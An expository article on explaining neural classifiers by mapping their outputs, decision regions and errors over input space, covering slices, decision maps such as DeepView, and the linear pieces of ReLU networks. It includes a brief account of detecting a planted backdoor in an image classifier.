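# Explaining neural classifiers by mapping their outputs and errors over input space

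## What there is to map: the classifier as a function of its inputs

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into "cat" or "dog". A neural classifier does this with a neural network, a long formula made of layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the constants in the formula, called weights, using labelled examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, so the network is a mathematical function that always gives the same output for the same input.

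Reading the weights does not reveal what the function does, because there may be millions of them and each affects many outputs. Some researchers therefore study what each unit inside the network responds to. Others map the function itself over the network's input space, showing which inputs lead to which outputs and where the outputs are wrong.

### From an input to a class

A network receives its input as a list of numbers. A 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image is a list of 784 brightness values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. Text also becomes a list of numbers, one code for each word or word fragment. A list of n numbers is a point in an n-dimensional space, just as a pair of numbers is a point on graph paper.

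The input space, written Ω below, is the set of all inputs the network accepts. It is far larger than the set of inputs anyone would want to classify. Most possible 28 by 28 images look like television static, but the network still assigns each one a class. The data distribution describes how likely inputs are to occur in training or use, and for images almost all of that probability falls in a tiny part of Ω.

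For each input x the network computes one score per class. These scores are the logits, and f(x) stands for the whole list of them. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes a classifier in this way, as a function from an input vector to a vector of logits, which a further formula converts into probabilities. The usual formula is softmax. With logits z₁ to zₘ, the probability of class j is

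pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ)).

Softmax turns logits of 3, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit and, since softmax keeps the order of the scores, the largest probability. However, softmax loses the overall level of the logits, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Logits of 13, 11 and 10, for example, give the same three probabilities. Two inputs can therefore have very different values on a map of logits but the same values on a map of probabilities.

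With only two classes, a classifier needs just one score, a real number z whose sign gives the class. *On the Topology of Neural Network Superlevel Sets* (2026) uses this set-up. The probability of the positive class is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which is the value softmax gives that class when its logit is z and the other logit is 0.

### A network small enough to check by hand

One very small classifier will serve as the example throughout. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, so its input space is a square. Its score is

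z = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 1,

where ReLU is the function that passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network predicts class 1 when z is positive and class 0 otherwise. The correct rule is simpler: an input belongs to class 1 when x₁ exceeds 1/2, whatever the value of x₂.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | First ReLU | Second ReLU | z | Predicted class | Correct class |
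|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| (−0.5, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.2, 0.9) | 1.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

The network is right at the first two points and wrong at the third, where it gives class 1 a probability of 0.52. On a test set where x₂ happened to be near zero at every point, the network would make no mistakes of this sort and would score 100%.

### The objects that can be mapped

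The most complete object is the *graph* of the function, the set of all pairs of an input and its output:

{(x, f(x)) : x in Ω}.

For the two-input example, the graph is a surface over the square with height z. All the other objects come from the graph, though some also require extra information such as the correct labels.

The *output manifold*, or image, is the set of outputs that the network can produce:

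f(Ω) = {f(x) : x in Ω}.

*Learning to Compress* (2024) applies the same definition to every layer of a network. It measures the dimension of the resulting set by the average rank of the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input at a point. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the output can move. "Manifold" strictly refers to smooth sets. ReLU networks can produce sets with creases and corners, so "image" is the safer word for those.

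Going the other way, from outputs back to inputs, a *level set* contains all inputs that receive exactly the same output c. *Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets* (2026) writes it as

{x in Ω : f(x) = c}.

A *preimage* does the same for a whole set O of outputs:

f⁻¹(O) = {x in Ω : f(x) is in O}.

A user might choose O to be "every output in which the probability of 'stop sign' is above 0.9". *PREMAP* (2024) restricts the search to a box of inputs, such as all versions of one image in which no pixel changes by more than a set amount. Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) say in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* that even with this restriction, computing the exact preimage is intractable when the inputs have many dimensions, and their software approximates it.

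A *decision region* is the set of all inputs with the same predicted class:

Rₖ = {x in Ω : fₖ(x) > fⱼ(x) for every other class j}.

The set of inputs assigned to class k is also the preimage of the outputs in which logit k is the largest. *PREMAP* illustrates this with a network with two inputs and four output scores, where the region labelled "parking lot 1" is the preimage of the outputs whose first score is at least as large as each of the other three.

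Papers treat ties differently. *PREMAP* uses "at least as large", so a tied input falls in more than one region. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) requires an unambiguous class for every input, so the regions fill the space without overlapping. In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) let the prediction at a tie be a set of several labels, so the tied input belongs to no region. Ties usually take up no volume, so the choice seldom changes a measurement.

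The *decision boundary* is where the predicted class changes. Burfitt and colleagues define it by looking at the surroundings of a point:

B = {x : every ball around x, however small, contains two inputs with different predicted classes}.

For a classifier with a single score z, *Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets* defines the boundary as a level set, which is z = 0 if the sign of z determines the class. The two definitions usually agree, but they differ if the score touches zero without changing sign or stays at zero over a whole area. Both also treat inputs as continuous, although digital images are discrete. A pixel can have brightness 100 or 101 but nothing in between, so the boundary runs through points that don't correspond to any possible image file.

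The *output distribution* records how often each output occurs. If μ(x) is the weight given to input x and the weights sum to one, the share of output z is

P(z) = the sum of μ(x) over all x in Ω with f(x) = z.

*Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives every possible image the same weight, including pure static. A histogram of outputs on a test set instead uses the data distribution as the weighting μ. The two output distributions measure different things and can look completely different, so an output distribution means little unless its weighting is stated.

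The last two objects bring in the correct answers. Let y(x) be the correct class of x, and let the loss ℓ be a number that grows as the output gets worse. The *error function* is then

e(x) = ℓ(f(x), y(x)).

The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) writes the loss as F(θ, x), where θ is the weights and x is the input, which shows that either can vary. The error function here is the loss as the input varies and the weights stay fixed, whereas the better-known loss landscape, plotted in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2017), is the loss as the weights vary.

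The *error set* contains every input that the network classifies wrongly:

E = {x in Ω : the predicted class of x differs from y(x)}.

The point (0.2, 0.9) is in the error set E of the two-input example. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) write μ(E) for the probability that an input drawn from the data distribution lands in E. This is the ordinary error rate, which a test set estimates.

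Both error objects depend on y(x), which is seldom available for every input outside invented examples. People have labelled only some photographs. An image of static may have no correct class, in which case the error function is undefined there until someone decides what the network should do.

### Why nobody can fill in the whole table

With two inputs, a table of the function is easy to make. A hundred values along each axis give 10,000 points, and a laptop can evaluate the example at all of them in an instant. Burfitt and colleagues use this grid to show why the approach becomes impractical with more inputs. The same coverage takes 100ⁿ points for n inputs, so three inputs need a million points and ten need 10²⁰. The grid also doesn't guarantee anything about the function's values between its points.

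There are only finitely many possible digital images of a given size, so a complete table of a classifier's outputs exists in principle. Liu and colleagues made one for a toy problem by shrinking images of handwritten zeros and ones to 5 by 5 pixels, each either black or white, and running all 2²⁵ possible images, about 34 million, through a small network. At 8 by 8 pixels there are 2⁶⁴ images, and a computer that classified a billion every second would need nearly 600 years. Liu and colleagues went on to study greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, of which there are 256⁷⁸⁴, a number with 1,889 digits. Faster hardware makes no difference at that scale, since every extra pixel multiplies the count by 256.

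Mapping is still possible because the table is highly repetitive. A formula with a manageable number of weights generates every entry, and neighbouring inputs often share a simple rule. Some methods use the formula to derive results about whole areas of input space. Others evaluate the network on a slice or a sample of inputs, which takes less computation, but the results cover only those inputs unless a further argument extends them.

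### Early maps

The counting problem does not arise for networks with two inputs, and some of the early pictures of network functions came from them. In the late 1980s Alexis Wieland of the MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation, proposed a test problem in which a network must tell which of two spirals a point belongs to. The problem has 194 points, and the spirals wind three times around the origin and around each other. *Two Spirals*, the file that describes the benchmark, describes such problems as interesting because the response of any unit in the network can be displayed as a picture when the inputs are points on a plane.

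Kevin Lang and Michael Witbrock worked on the problem in *Learning to tell two spirals apart* (1989), a paper from a 1988 summer school. Their network had three hidden layers of five units each and 138 weights in total, and with standard training it needed about 20,000 passes through the 194 points. They also drew its output over the plane. Fahlman and Lebiere made a similar picture for their own network in *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture* (1991). They scanned the input across the plane and shaded each position white for a strongly positive output, black for a strongly negative one, and grey for anything near zero.

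Fahlman and Lebiere's network classified all 194 training points correctly. In the picture of its output, the spiral bands are smooth for about the first turn and a half but become lumpy farther out, where the training points are farther apart. This difference can't be seen from the perfect training score. *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (2017) describes the TensorFlow Playground, a modern tool that makes similar pictures by showing a small network's output as a coloured heat map, which users can watch during training.

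By 2000 researchers were also plotting functions with a practical use, such as a network model of how smoking and drinking affect the risk of lung cancer. The plots showed the effect of each input and how far the function departed from a straight line. Making them required only the model's inputs and outputs, so the same method worked for any predictive model.

### What a map is wanted for

Melnik and Pollack (1999) considered a network that performs its task well but remains a black box to its users. They asked what it has learned from its data, whether it generalises consistently, and for which inputs it is untrustworthy. To answer these questions, they wrote an algorithm that computes the exact decision regions of small networks, after replacing each unit's smooth response with an on-off switch.

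One of Melnik and Pollack's networks used three economic figures to predict whether the S&P 500 share index would rise or fall over the following month. It was right more than 80% of the time on its training data. The map showed 28 separate decision regions in the part of input space that held those data, most of them small and irregular, as if drawn around individual points. From the shape of the regions alone, Melnik and Pollack concluded that the network would probably do badly on new data, which its training accuracy gave no reason to expect. A test on later months would be needed to confirm this.

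Maps can also expose failures outside the test data. Another of Melnik and Pollack's networks learned to separate points inside a circle of radius 1 from points outside it. It did fairly well near the circle, but when they zoomed out, they found stray decision regions at least 50 units away, where the network had no training examples.

Random testing can also miss failures among ordinary inputs. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, then tested it on 20 million random points from the spheres and found no errors. A deliberate search still found errors on the same spheres. The random test had shown that the error set was very small, but it could not rule out errors or locate them.

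Mapping can also help compare networks, especially when their scores are close. Melnik and Pollack trained two networks to recognise a vowel sound, one from two measurements of the sound and one from four. In one area of input space, both classified the training data perfectly, but the first used many disconnected regions and the second used a single region, which suggests that the extra measurements had given the second network a more regular rule. *Coloring black boxes* (2003) projects network outputs onto a plane and uses the resulting pictures to compare different solutions to one problem, to check whether classifications stay the same under small changes to the inputs, and to place a new input among known ones, so that a user can judge how far to trust the network's answer.

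## Pictures on a plane: slices and projections

A flat picture can show the whole input space of a classifier with two inputs. A classifier of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs has 3,072 inputs, so a flat picture has to leave out nearly all of its input space. Researchers choose what to keep in one of two ways. To make a *slice*, they cut a true plane through input space and evaluate the network point by point on it. To make a *projection*, they arrange a data set on a page so that similar items lie close together, then estimate which input would belong at each empty position.

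Slices and projections look alike, with a coloured region for each class and borders between them. On a slice, a formula gives the input behind every pixel, and a straight line on the picture is a straight line in input space, but a projection bends and stretches input space in ways that are hard to see from the picture.

### Slices through three images

Three points that don't lie on one line determine a plane. If a, b and c are three images, each written as a list of pixel values, the plane through them consists of the points

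x(s, t) = a + s(b − a) + t(c − a),

where s and t can be any numbers. Setting both to 0 gives image a, setting only s to 1 gives b, and setting only t to 1 gives c. Between the three lie blends. With s and t both at 1/3, the result is the average of the three images, which looks like three photographs printed on top of each other. To draw the slice, a program steps through a grid of values for s and t, runs the network on each x(s, t) and colours the pixel by the predicted class. For a ReLU network, a program can also calculate the exact linear pieces on the slice, so that nothing slips between the grid points.

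In the two-input example, a slice is a line. On the slice x₂ = 0, the two ReLU terms in the score are equal, so the score becomes 2 ReLU(x₁) − 1 and the predicted class switches at x₁ = 1/2, as the correct rule requires. The network looks perfect on this slice and on every other slice with a fixed x₂ between −1/2 and 1/2, but on the slice x₂ = 0.9 the class switches at x₁ = 0.1, which is the wrong place.

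The choice of plane matters for images too. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) cut planes through images with shuffled pixels and found large, smooth regions with little detail. On planes through images of random static, one network classified every point as "bird".

They also proved that some uniformity is unavoidable. Take a network with n inputs and one output, all between 0 and 1, and suppose that

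|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ (L/√n) · ‖x − y‖

for every pair of inputs, where ‖x − y‖ is the ordinary distance between them. The number L limits how steep the function can be. For an image of random pixels, the output then lies within t of its median value with probability at least

1 − L · exp(−2πnt²/L²) / (πt√n).

With 3,072 inputs, L = 5 and t = 0.1, this comes to more than 99.98%. With L = 50, the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. Trained image classifiers can change their output sharply over short distances, so the proof may not apply to them, even though the pictures show the uniformity it predicts.

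For this reason, Somepalli and colleagues drew their main slices through three real images. They used the construction above with perpendicular axes, although their printed formula omits the starting image a. The frame extends slightly beyond the three images. Outside the triangle they form, pixel values can fall below black or rise above white, so parts of the picture may show the network's response to inputs that no image file could contain.

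### The same network trained twice

Two runs of the same training program produce different networks because the weights start at random values and the training images arrive in random order. These networks may have similar test accuracy but compute different functions, as Sarwate (2023) explains in *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*. Researchers call it churn when two such networks disagree about a test input. Slices let researchers also look for disagreement at points between the test inputs.

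Somepalli and colleagues trained seven kinds of network three times each on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then drew the class regions of all 21 networks on the plane through three pictures, one each of an aeroplane, a frog and a bird. The convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, had similar regions. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, which first cut the image into patches, consistently had an "automobile" region that the convolutional networks lacked. Fully connected networks, which are not designed to account for which pixels are neighbours, had the most fragmented regions. The regions were much more alike between repeated runs of one design than between different designs.

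To check this on more than one plane, they measured how often two networks agree:

R = the average, over many planes, of (grid points where both predict the same class) / (all grid points).

Somepalli and colleagues used 500 planes with 2,500 points each, or 1.25 million evaluations per network. They compare their score to "intersection over union", a common measure of overlap, but it is a plain rate of agreement because they divide by the number of grid points. They also calculated agreement on the 10,000 test images and on 100,000 copies that they had flipped, cropped, rotated, blurred or recoloured.

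| Network | Agreement on test images | Agreement on altered test images | Agreement on planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-30 (convolutional, very wide) | 96.2% | 84.8% | 86.6% |
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 96.0% | 84.0% | 83.7% |
| Vision transformer | 86.9% | 78.4% | 75.1% |
| MLP-Mixer | 82.6% | 69.9% | 66.5% |

Two runs of ResNet-18 disagreed on about 4% of test images but on 16% of the points on the planes. They disagreed almost as often on the altered photographs, which a person would still recognise, so the strange blended images that fill a slice are not the only cause. Disagreement on test images therefore understates how much two runs differ, even on inputs fairly close to the test set.

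The scores are harder to interpret on their own because they have no natural zero. Any two accurate networks will put the right classes around the three images, so they will agree over much of the plane whatever else they have learned. Higher agreement between runs also doesn't imply higher accuracy. The vision transformers agreed with each other more than the MLP-Mixers did, but got only 75% of test images right, compared with 82% for the MLP-Mixers.

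Some training choices made runs more alike. Wider convolutional networks agreed more, as did networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights at which small changes do little harm. Sharpness-aware minimisation raised the agreement between ResNet-18 runs from 83.7% to 87.2%. Somepalli and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a "student" network learns from the outputs of a trained "teacher". In almost every pairing, the student's regions matched the teacher's more closely than did those of a normally trained network with the student's design and starting weights.

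### Double descent on a slice

As networks get larger, their test error sometimes falls, rises to a peak and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. The peak occurs near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network is just large enough to fit its training data. Somepalli and colleagues used slices to examine the functions that networks learn near this threshold. They trained versions of ResNet-18 with widths from k = 1 to k = 64, the standard size, for 4,000 passes through the data. They trained one set of networks on correct labels and another on data with 20% of the labels wrong.

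Double descent was clear with the wrong labels. Test error reached a low at k = 4, peaked at k = 10 and then fell. On one plane through three correctly labelled training images, the network with k = 4 got only one of the three right. The network with k = 10 got all three right but broke the plane up into many small regions. By k = 20 the regions were smooth again. The number of connected regions, averaged over 1,000 planes, peaked sharply at the threshold. Agreement between runs was high for narrow and wide networks but dropped in between, so each run broke up the planes differently.

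The extra errors may come from the wrong labels themselves. To fit one, a network must surround the image with an island of the wrong class, and a test image could fall in that island. The errors could also arise because the boundaries wobble more than is needed to fit the training data. To find out which mattered more, Somepalli and colleagues measured how far each training image was from the edge of its region in random directions. Above k = 10, the islands around wrongly labelled images grew while the test error fell. Wide networks also fitted almost all the wrong labels with fewer regions. Both results suggest that unnecessary wobble in the boundaries was the main cause of the peak.

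This evidence comes from one network design and one set of images, and the link to the threshold is only approximate. When some labels were wrong, test error peaked when the network still had not fit all the wrong labels, whereas in simple linear models it peaks where the fit becomes perfect. The region count also depends on the choice of planes, since two regions that look separate on a slice may connect outside it.

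### From a scatter plot back to input space

A slice through three images shows only those three data points. To show hundreds on one page, researchers use a projection method such as t-SNE or UMAP, which places each point so that its nearest neighbours in the data stay near it on the page. The resulting scatter plot shows how the data are grouped, but the space between the points is blank.

A *decision map* colours the blank space. It requires an *inverse projection*, a function P⁻¹ that maps a position on the page to an input. For each pixel p, a program finds the input P⁻¹(p), runs the classifier on it and colours the pixel by the predicted class. Rodrigues, Espadoto and colleagues developed an early version of the method in *Constructing and Visualizing High-Quality Classifier Decision Boundary Maps* (2019).

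Usually no true inverse exists, because several inputs may land on the same spot and most spots have no data. In *UnProjection*, Espadoto, Appleby and colleagues (2021) approximate one by training a second neural network, which takes two coordinates and outputs a complete input. It learns to turn the position of each data point back into something close to the original. On a map of handwritten digits, a user can move the pointer from a 0 to a 6 and watch one turn into the other. The method works with any projection, but its accuracy is unknown where there is no data, because there are no original inputs to compare with.

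### DeepView

The projections above use only the data, so they may separate images by features that the classifier does not use. *DeepView* (Schulz, Hinder and Hammer, 2019) uses the classifier to determine which images belong together.

They begin by redefining distance. Two photographs of the same object can have very different pixel values just because one is brighter. DeepView therefore adds up the changes in the network's prediction on the way from one image to the other. With equally spaced points p₀ to pₙ on the straight line from x to y, the distance is

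d(x, y) ≈ the sum over i from 1 to n of [(1 − λ) · J(pᵢ₋₁, pᵢ) + λ · ‖pᵢ₋₁ − pᵢ‖].

J is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the class probabilities at two neighbouring points. It is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The second term is ordinary distance, which keeps images apart even if the network gives them the same probabilities. The number λ balances the two terms, and Schulz and colleagues set it to 0.65.

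The points along the way matter because two images can have the same class but lie in separate regions, with another class in between. Comparing only the end points would show no difference in their predictions, but the sum includes the change out of the class and the change back. In a toy example, the distance was 0.06 between two points in one region and 1.01 between two points in separate regions of the same class.

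UMAP then uses these distances to arrange the images on the page. For the inverse projection, DeepView lays a fine grid over the page and assigns an image to each grid position:

P⁻¹(y) = u₁(y)·θ₁ + … + uₙ(y)·θₙ.

Each θ is a reference image linked to one of the data points. The weights u add up to one and are largest for data points near y. The program chooses the reference images so that the data points, when mapped back from the plane, match their originals as closely as possible. Finally, it runs the network on the image at each grid position and colours that position by predicted class, using stronger colour where the network's confidence is higher.

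Schulz and colleagues tested the method on 300 CIFAR-10 test images and a network with 91.7% accuracy. They first checked whether neighbours on the page received similar predictions, by guessing the network's class for each image from its five nearest neighbours. The guess was correct for 96.3% of images, compared with 18.3% when UMAP used ordinary distances. Much of the improvement is expected, because the method used the network's predictions to calculate the distances.

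The accuracy of the coloured background is a harder test. Schulz and colleagues projected images onto the plane and back, then checked whether the network still gave them the same class. It did for 99.5% of the images used to build the inverse projection but only 83.3% of held-out images, so about one in six held-out images had the wrong background colour. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, 95.0% of held-out images kept their class.

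The maps did help to find problems. Schulz and colleagues slightly altered a picture of a ship to fool the network and added this adversarial example to the CIFAR-10 images. It showed up in a small pocket of "car" inside the "ship" region, and the images that the inverse projection produced for that pocket still looked like ships. In another test, they planted a backdoor in a clothing classifier by adding a small pattern to some training images and changing their labels. The network still had 90% accuracy on clean images, so its score gave little sign of tampering. On the map, some bags appeared next to the trousers, and the images generated for that area had the pattern in one corner. However, 20 of the 600 images on the map contained the pattern. DeepView builds new images by blending the ones it is given, so it could hardly have revealed the backdoor without those 20.

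Calculating the distances took about 90 seconds, but the work grows with the square of the number of images. *DeepVisualInsight* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) uses a faster method to map a whole training run. It draws one map per stage and keeps successive maps similar enough to follow as an animation. In one example, the maps follow a network being trained to resist adversarial examples. As the boundary moves to take in these examples, a nearby test image ends up on the wrong side. However, the inverse projection converts each point on the map into values in a hidden layer, not into an input. The maps therefore show how the last part of the network divides up those values, and a point may not correspond to any image.

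### The surface limitation

Wang, Machado and Telea (2023) compared DeepView with two other methods in *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision-Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models* and found that no method was consistently the best. They also found that, on a data set with three inputs, the maps from all three methods showed only a thin surface inside the input space.

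The two-input example has the same problem with one dimension fewer. Suppose the map of the network is a line, and its inverse projection sends each position t on the line to the input (t, 0). The map then shows the class changing at t = 1/2. If the data had instead lain along a curve, the inverse projection might send t to (t, 1 − t²), and the map of the same network would show a change at t = 0. Both maps are accurate for the inputs they cover, but each covers only a curve, which takes up none of the square's area.

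In *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, Wang and Telea (2024) studied how far the problem extends by training six kinds of classifier on three measurements of iris flowers, few enough that the whole input space can be drawn. In each case, the map's surface crossed the true decision boundary roughly at right angles. A border on the map is only the line where the two meet. One classifier, a decision tree, had two separate regions for the same class, and only one of the three mapping methods showed both.

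The surface is impossible to draw with more inputs, so Wang and Telea estimated its dimension. They took the 120 nearest neighbours of each point and counted how many independent directions accounted for 95% of the neighbours' spread. They did this for the original data and again after projecting the data onto the plane and mapping it back. DBM and SDBM in the table are the two methods besides DeepView.

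| Data | Inputs | Dimension of original data | After DBM | After SDBM | After DeepView |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial clusters | 100 | 66.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Smartphone motion readings | 561 | 54.0 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 6.9 |
| MNIST handwritten digits | 784 | 53.3 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 6.0 |

Wang and Telea then measured the dimension of the set of inputs behind the pixels. For DBM and SDBM it was exactly 2 almost everywhere. DeepView averaged 2.2, with higher values near the data, but these fell to about 2 when they zoomed in. DeepView's inputs also form a surface, though a more crumpled one, because it bends to pass close to the data points.

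The estimates are rough. The artificial clusters actually have 100 dimensions, and other researchers have estimated MNIST's dimension at between 13 and 33. Wang and Telea also used only two real data sets and one way of estimating dimension. Even with these limitations, the data have far more than two dimensions.

Existing inverse projections consist of smooth pieces, so they can map a flat page only to a surface in the input space. Wang and Telea point out that an inverse projection could in principle fill a larger space, since mathematicians have known since 1890 of continuous curves that fill an entire square. Even a space-filling map, drawn at 500 by 500 pixels, would show the network's answer for only 250,000 inputs.

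A slice is also a surface, but the person who draws it chooses its position. The data and the method determine the position of a decision map's surface, and users can't easily tell where it is. Wang and Telea extended their study in *Investigating Desirable Properties of Inverse Projections* and found that smoother surfaces follow the data less closely. A smooth surface shows more of how the classifier behaves away from its training data, while a rough one stays near examples the user knows.

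### Newer decision maps

One response is to make the surface easier to predict. *Inverting Multidimensional Scaling Projections Using Data Point Multilateration* (Blumberg, Wang and colleagues, 2024) inverts multidimensional scaling, a projection that tries to preserve distances. It uses a technique from satellite navigation, which finds a position from its distances to known points. For each position in the projection, the method looks for the input whose distances to the data points best match the distances in the projection. The method has few settings and a simple geometric meaning. A later version, *MultiInv* (2025), also produces decision maps.

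*ShapDBM* (Watkin, Archambault and Telea, 2026) instead arranges images by their Shapley values, which measure how much each input, such as one pixel, contributed to a prediction, averaged over many combinations of the other inputs. Images that the network classifies for similar reasons should have similar Shapley values, even if one shows a light digit and the other a dark one. The inverse projection still maps points on the plane back to ordinary images.

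The results were mixed. Watkin and colleagues measured the share of images that landed on a pixel with the colour of their predicted class. For SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, this share rose from 25.3% with an ordinary projection to 85.4%. It fell from about 96% to 91.8% for MNIST, and from 49.4% to 44.4% for four classes of CIFAR-10. The SVHN map took about 21 hours to compute, though a sample of 10,000 images gave a similar score in about three hours.

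The network was 95.3% accurate on SVHN, but the ordinary map was broken into many small regions that could make it look badly trained. The projection had caused most of this fragmentation. The new map had fewer regions, and some had a clear meaning. For example, light, grey and dark 3s had separate regions. Watkin and colleagues then retrained the network after reducing the images of 3s and 7s to their outlines, and accuracy rose by 1.3%. The result is promising, but choosing images this way requires already knowing which digit each one shows, which isn't possible with new photographs.

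ShapDBM still draws a single fixed surface, but *LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) lets the user move it. The method, loss-controlled inverse projection, trains a network to summarise in 16 numbers what the projection lost about each image. A second network rebuilds the image from those numbers and the position on the page. For handwritten digits, the position mostly determines which digit appears, and the numbers determine the style of writing.

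To move the surface, the user picks a position p on the page and a target image, then drags a slider α. The input at p becomes

D(p, z + α(z* − z)),

where D is the network that rebuilds images, z is the list of 16 numbers estimated for p, and z* is the list for the target. Nearby positions move as well, by an amount that shrinks with distance, so the surface bulges towards the target without tearing. A negative α pushes it the other way. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this on a classifier with three inputs and six classes, where the decision map changed as the surface swept through parts of input space that the original map had missed.

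They also tested how much more the moving surface can reach. With the slider at zero, the estimated dimension was about 2, as with earlier methods. Moving the slider through 50 settings towards one target raised it to about 3, and more targets would add dimensions. But the rebuilding network receives only 18 numbers, two for the position and 16 for the lost information, so no combination of sliders can reach more than an 18-dimensional part of the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images. The user also sees only one surface at a time and has to guess which target will bring an unexpected region into view.

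## Cutting input space into exact linear pieces

A ReLU network divides its input space into flat-sided pieces, and on each piece the whole network reduces to a linear function plus a constant, however many layers it has. The pieces and their formulas therefore give the logits at every input, whereas a picture built from a grid of points leaves gaps.

### Why the pieces are linear

Each unit in a ReLU network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and applies ReLU to the total. The unit is active when the total is positive and outputs zero otherwise. An input's *activation pattern* is the list of hidden units that are active for that input.

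With two hidden layers, the logits are

f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

The W's are tables of weights, the b's are lists of biases, and each D is a table that multiplies active units by 1 and inactive units by 0. The D's depend only on the activation pattern, so while the pattern stays the same, everything except x is constant, and multiplying out the brackets gives f(x) = Ax + c.

The two-input example has two hidden units, with totals x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Each total changes sign along one diagonal of the square, so the diagonals cut the square into four triangles.

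| Triangle | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Score z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | positive | positive | 2x₁ − 1 |
| Top | positive | negative | x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
| Bottom | negative | positive | x₁ − x₂ − 1 |
| Left | negative | negative | −1 |

In the right triangle, x₂ cancels out and the score is positive exactly when x₁ exceeds 1/2, which is the correct rule. The misclassified point (0.2, 0.9) is in the top triangle, where x₂ affects the score as much as x₁ does, although it should have no effect.

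Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove that the inputs sharing an activation pattern form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Within the region, each unit's on-or-off condition is a linear inequality, and the region is the set of inputs that satisfy all these inequalities. The preimage of a flat-sided set of logits is therefore a union of flat-sided pieces.

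### How many pieces there can be

In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches on or off along one flat wall. The wall is a line if there are two inputs, a plane if there are three, and a *hyperplane* in general. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) therefore treats the count as a geometry problem: into how many regions can n hyperplanes split space? In d dimensions, the greatest number is

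C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n. Two lines cut a plane into at most 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 regions, as in the example, and 100 lines cut it into at most 5,051. In ten dimensions, 100 hyperplanes can make about 19 trillion regions. If there are no more hyperplanes than dimensions, the sum equals 2ⁿ, so every activation pattern can occur.

More layers raise the maximum. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, proved that a network with d inputs and L layers of n units, where n is at least d, can have at least

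⌊n/d⌋^(d(L−1)) × [C(n, 0) + … + C(n, d)]

regions. The half-brackets mean rounding down. With two inputs and 40 hidden units, one layer gives at most 821 regions. Two layers of 20 can give at least 21,100, and four layers of 10 at least 875,000. No arrangement of N units can exceed 2^N, the number of possible patterns.

Montúfar and colleagues explain the effect of depth as folding. A layer can turn x₁ and x₂ into their absolute values, which lays the four quarters of the plane on top of each other. A boundary that the next layer draws in the folded plane then appears in all four quarters of the original plane, much as one cut through folded paper makes several holes. Each further layer can fold the plane again, which multiplies the number of copies.

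### How many pieces there usually are

The folding construction requires carefully chosen weights. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) show that such choices can be fragile. They took a known network that computes a sawtooth function with 2ⁿ teeth using only 3n + 4 units, and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases. Most of the linear pieces disappeared. Montúfar and colleagues had pointed out that a small enough change never destroys a region, so networks with very many regions are not isolated cases, though they could still be extremely rare.

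Hanin and Rolnick proved that, for networks with random weights, the average number of regions along a line of fixed length grows in proportion to the number of units, regardless of depth. A unit adds a boundary on the line each time its total input crosses zero, and with random weights of ordinary size this seldom happens many times. They then trained networks on MNIST handwritten digits to between 95% and 98% test accuracy, and the number of regions along a line stayed close to the number of units throughout training.

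Their second paper extends the proof from lines to volumes. With N units and d inputs, where N is at least d, the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most (TN)ᵈ/d!. The constant T depends on how steeply the units respond and how tightly their biases cluster. For 96 units and two inputs, a simpler version of the argument gives an estimate of 96²/2 = 4,608 regions in the whole plane, and untrained networks had about that many. Hanin and Rolnick tried to raise the number by training networks to memorise random labels for random points, a task that benefits from many regions, but the count rose only by a small factor.

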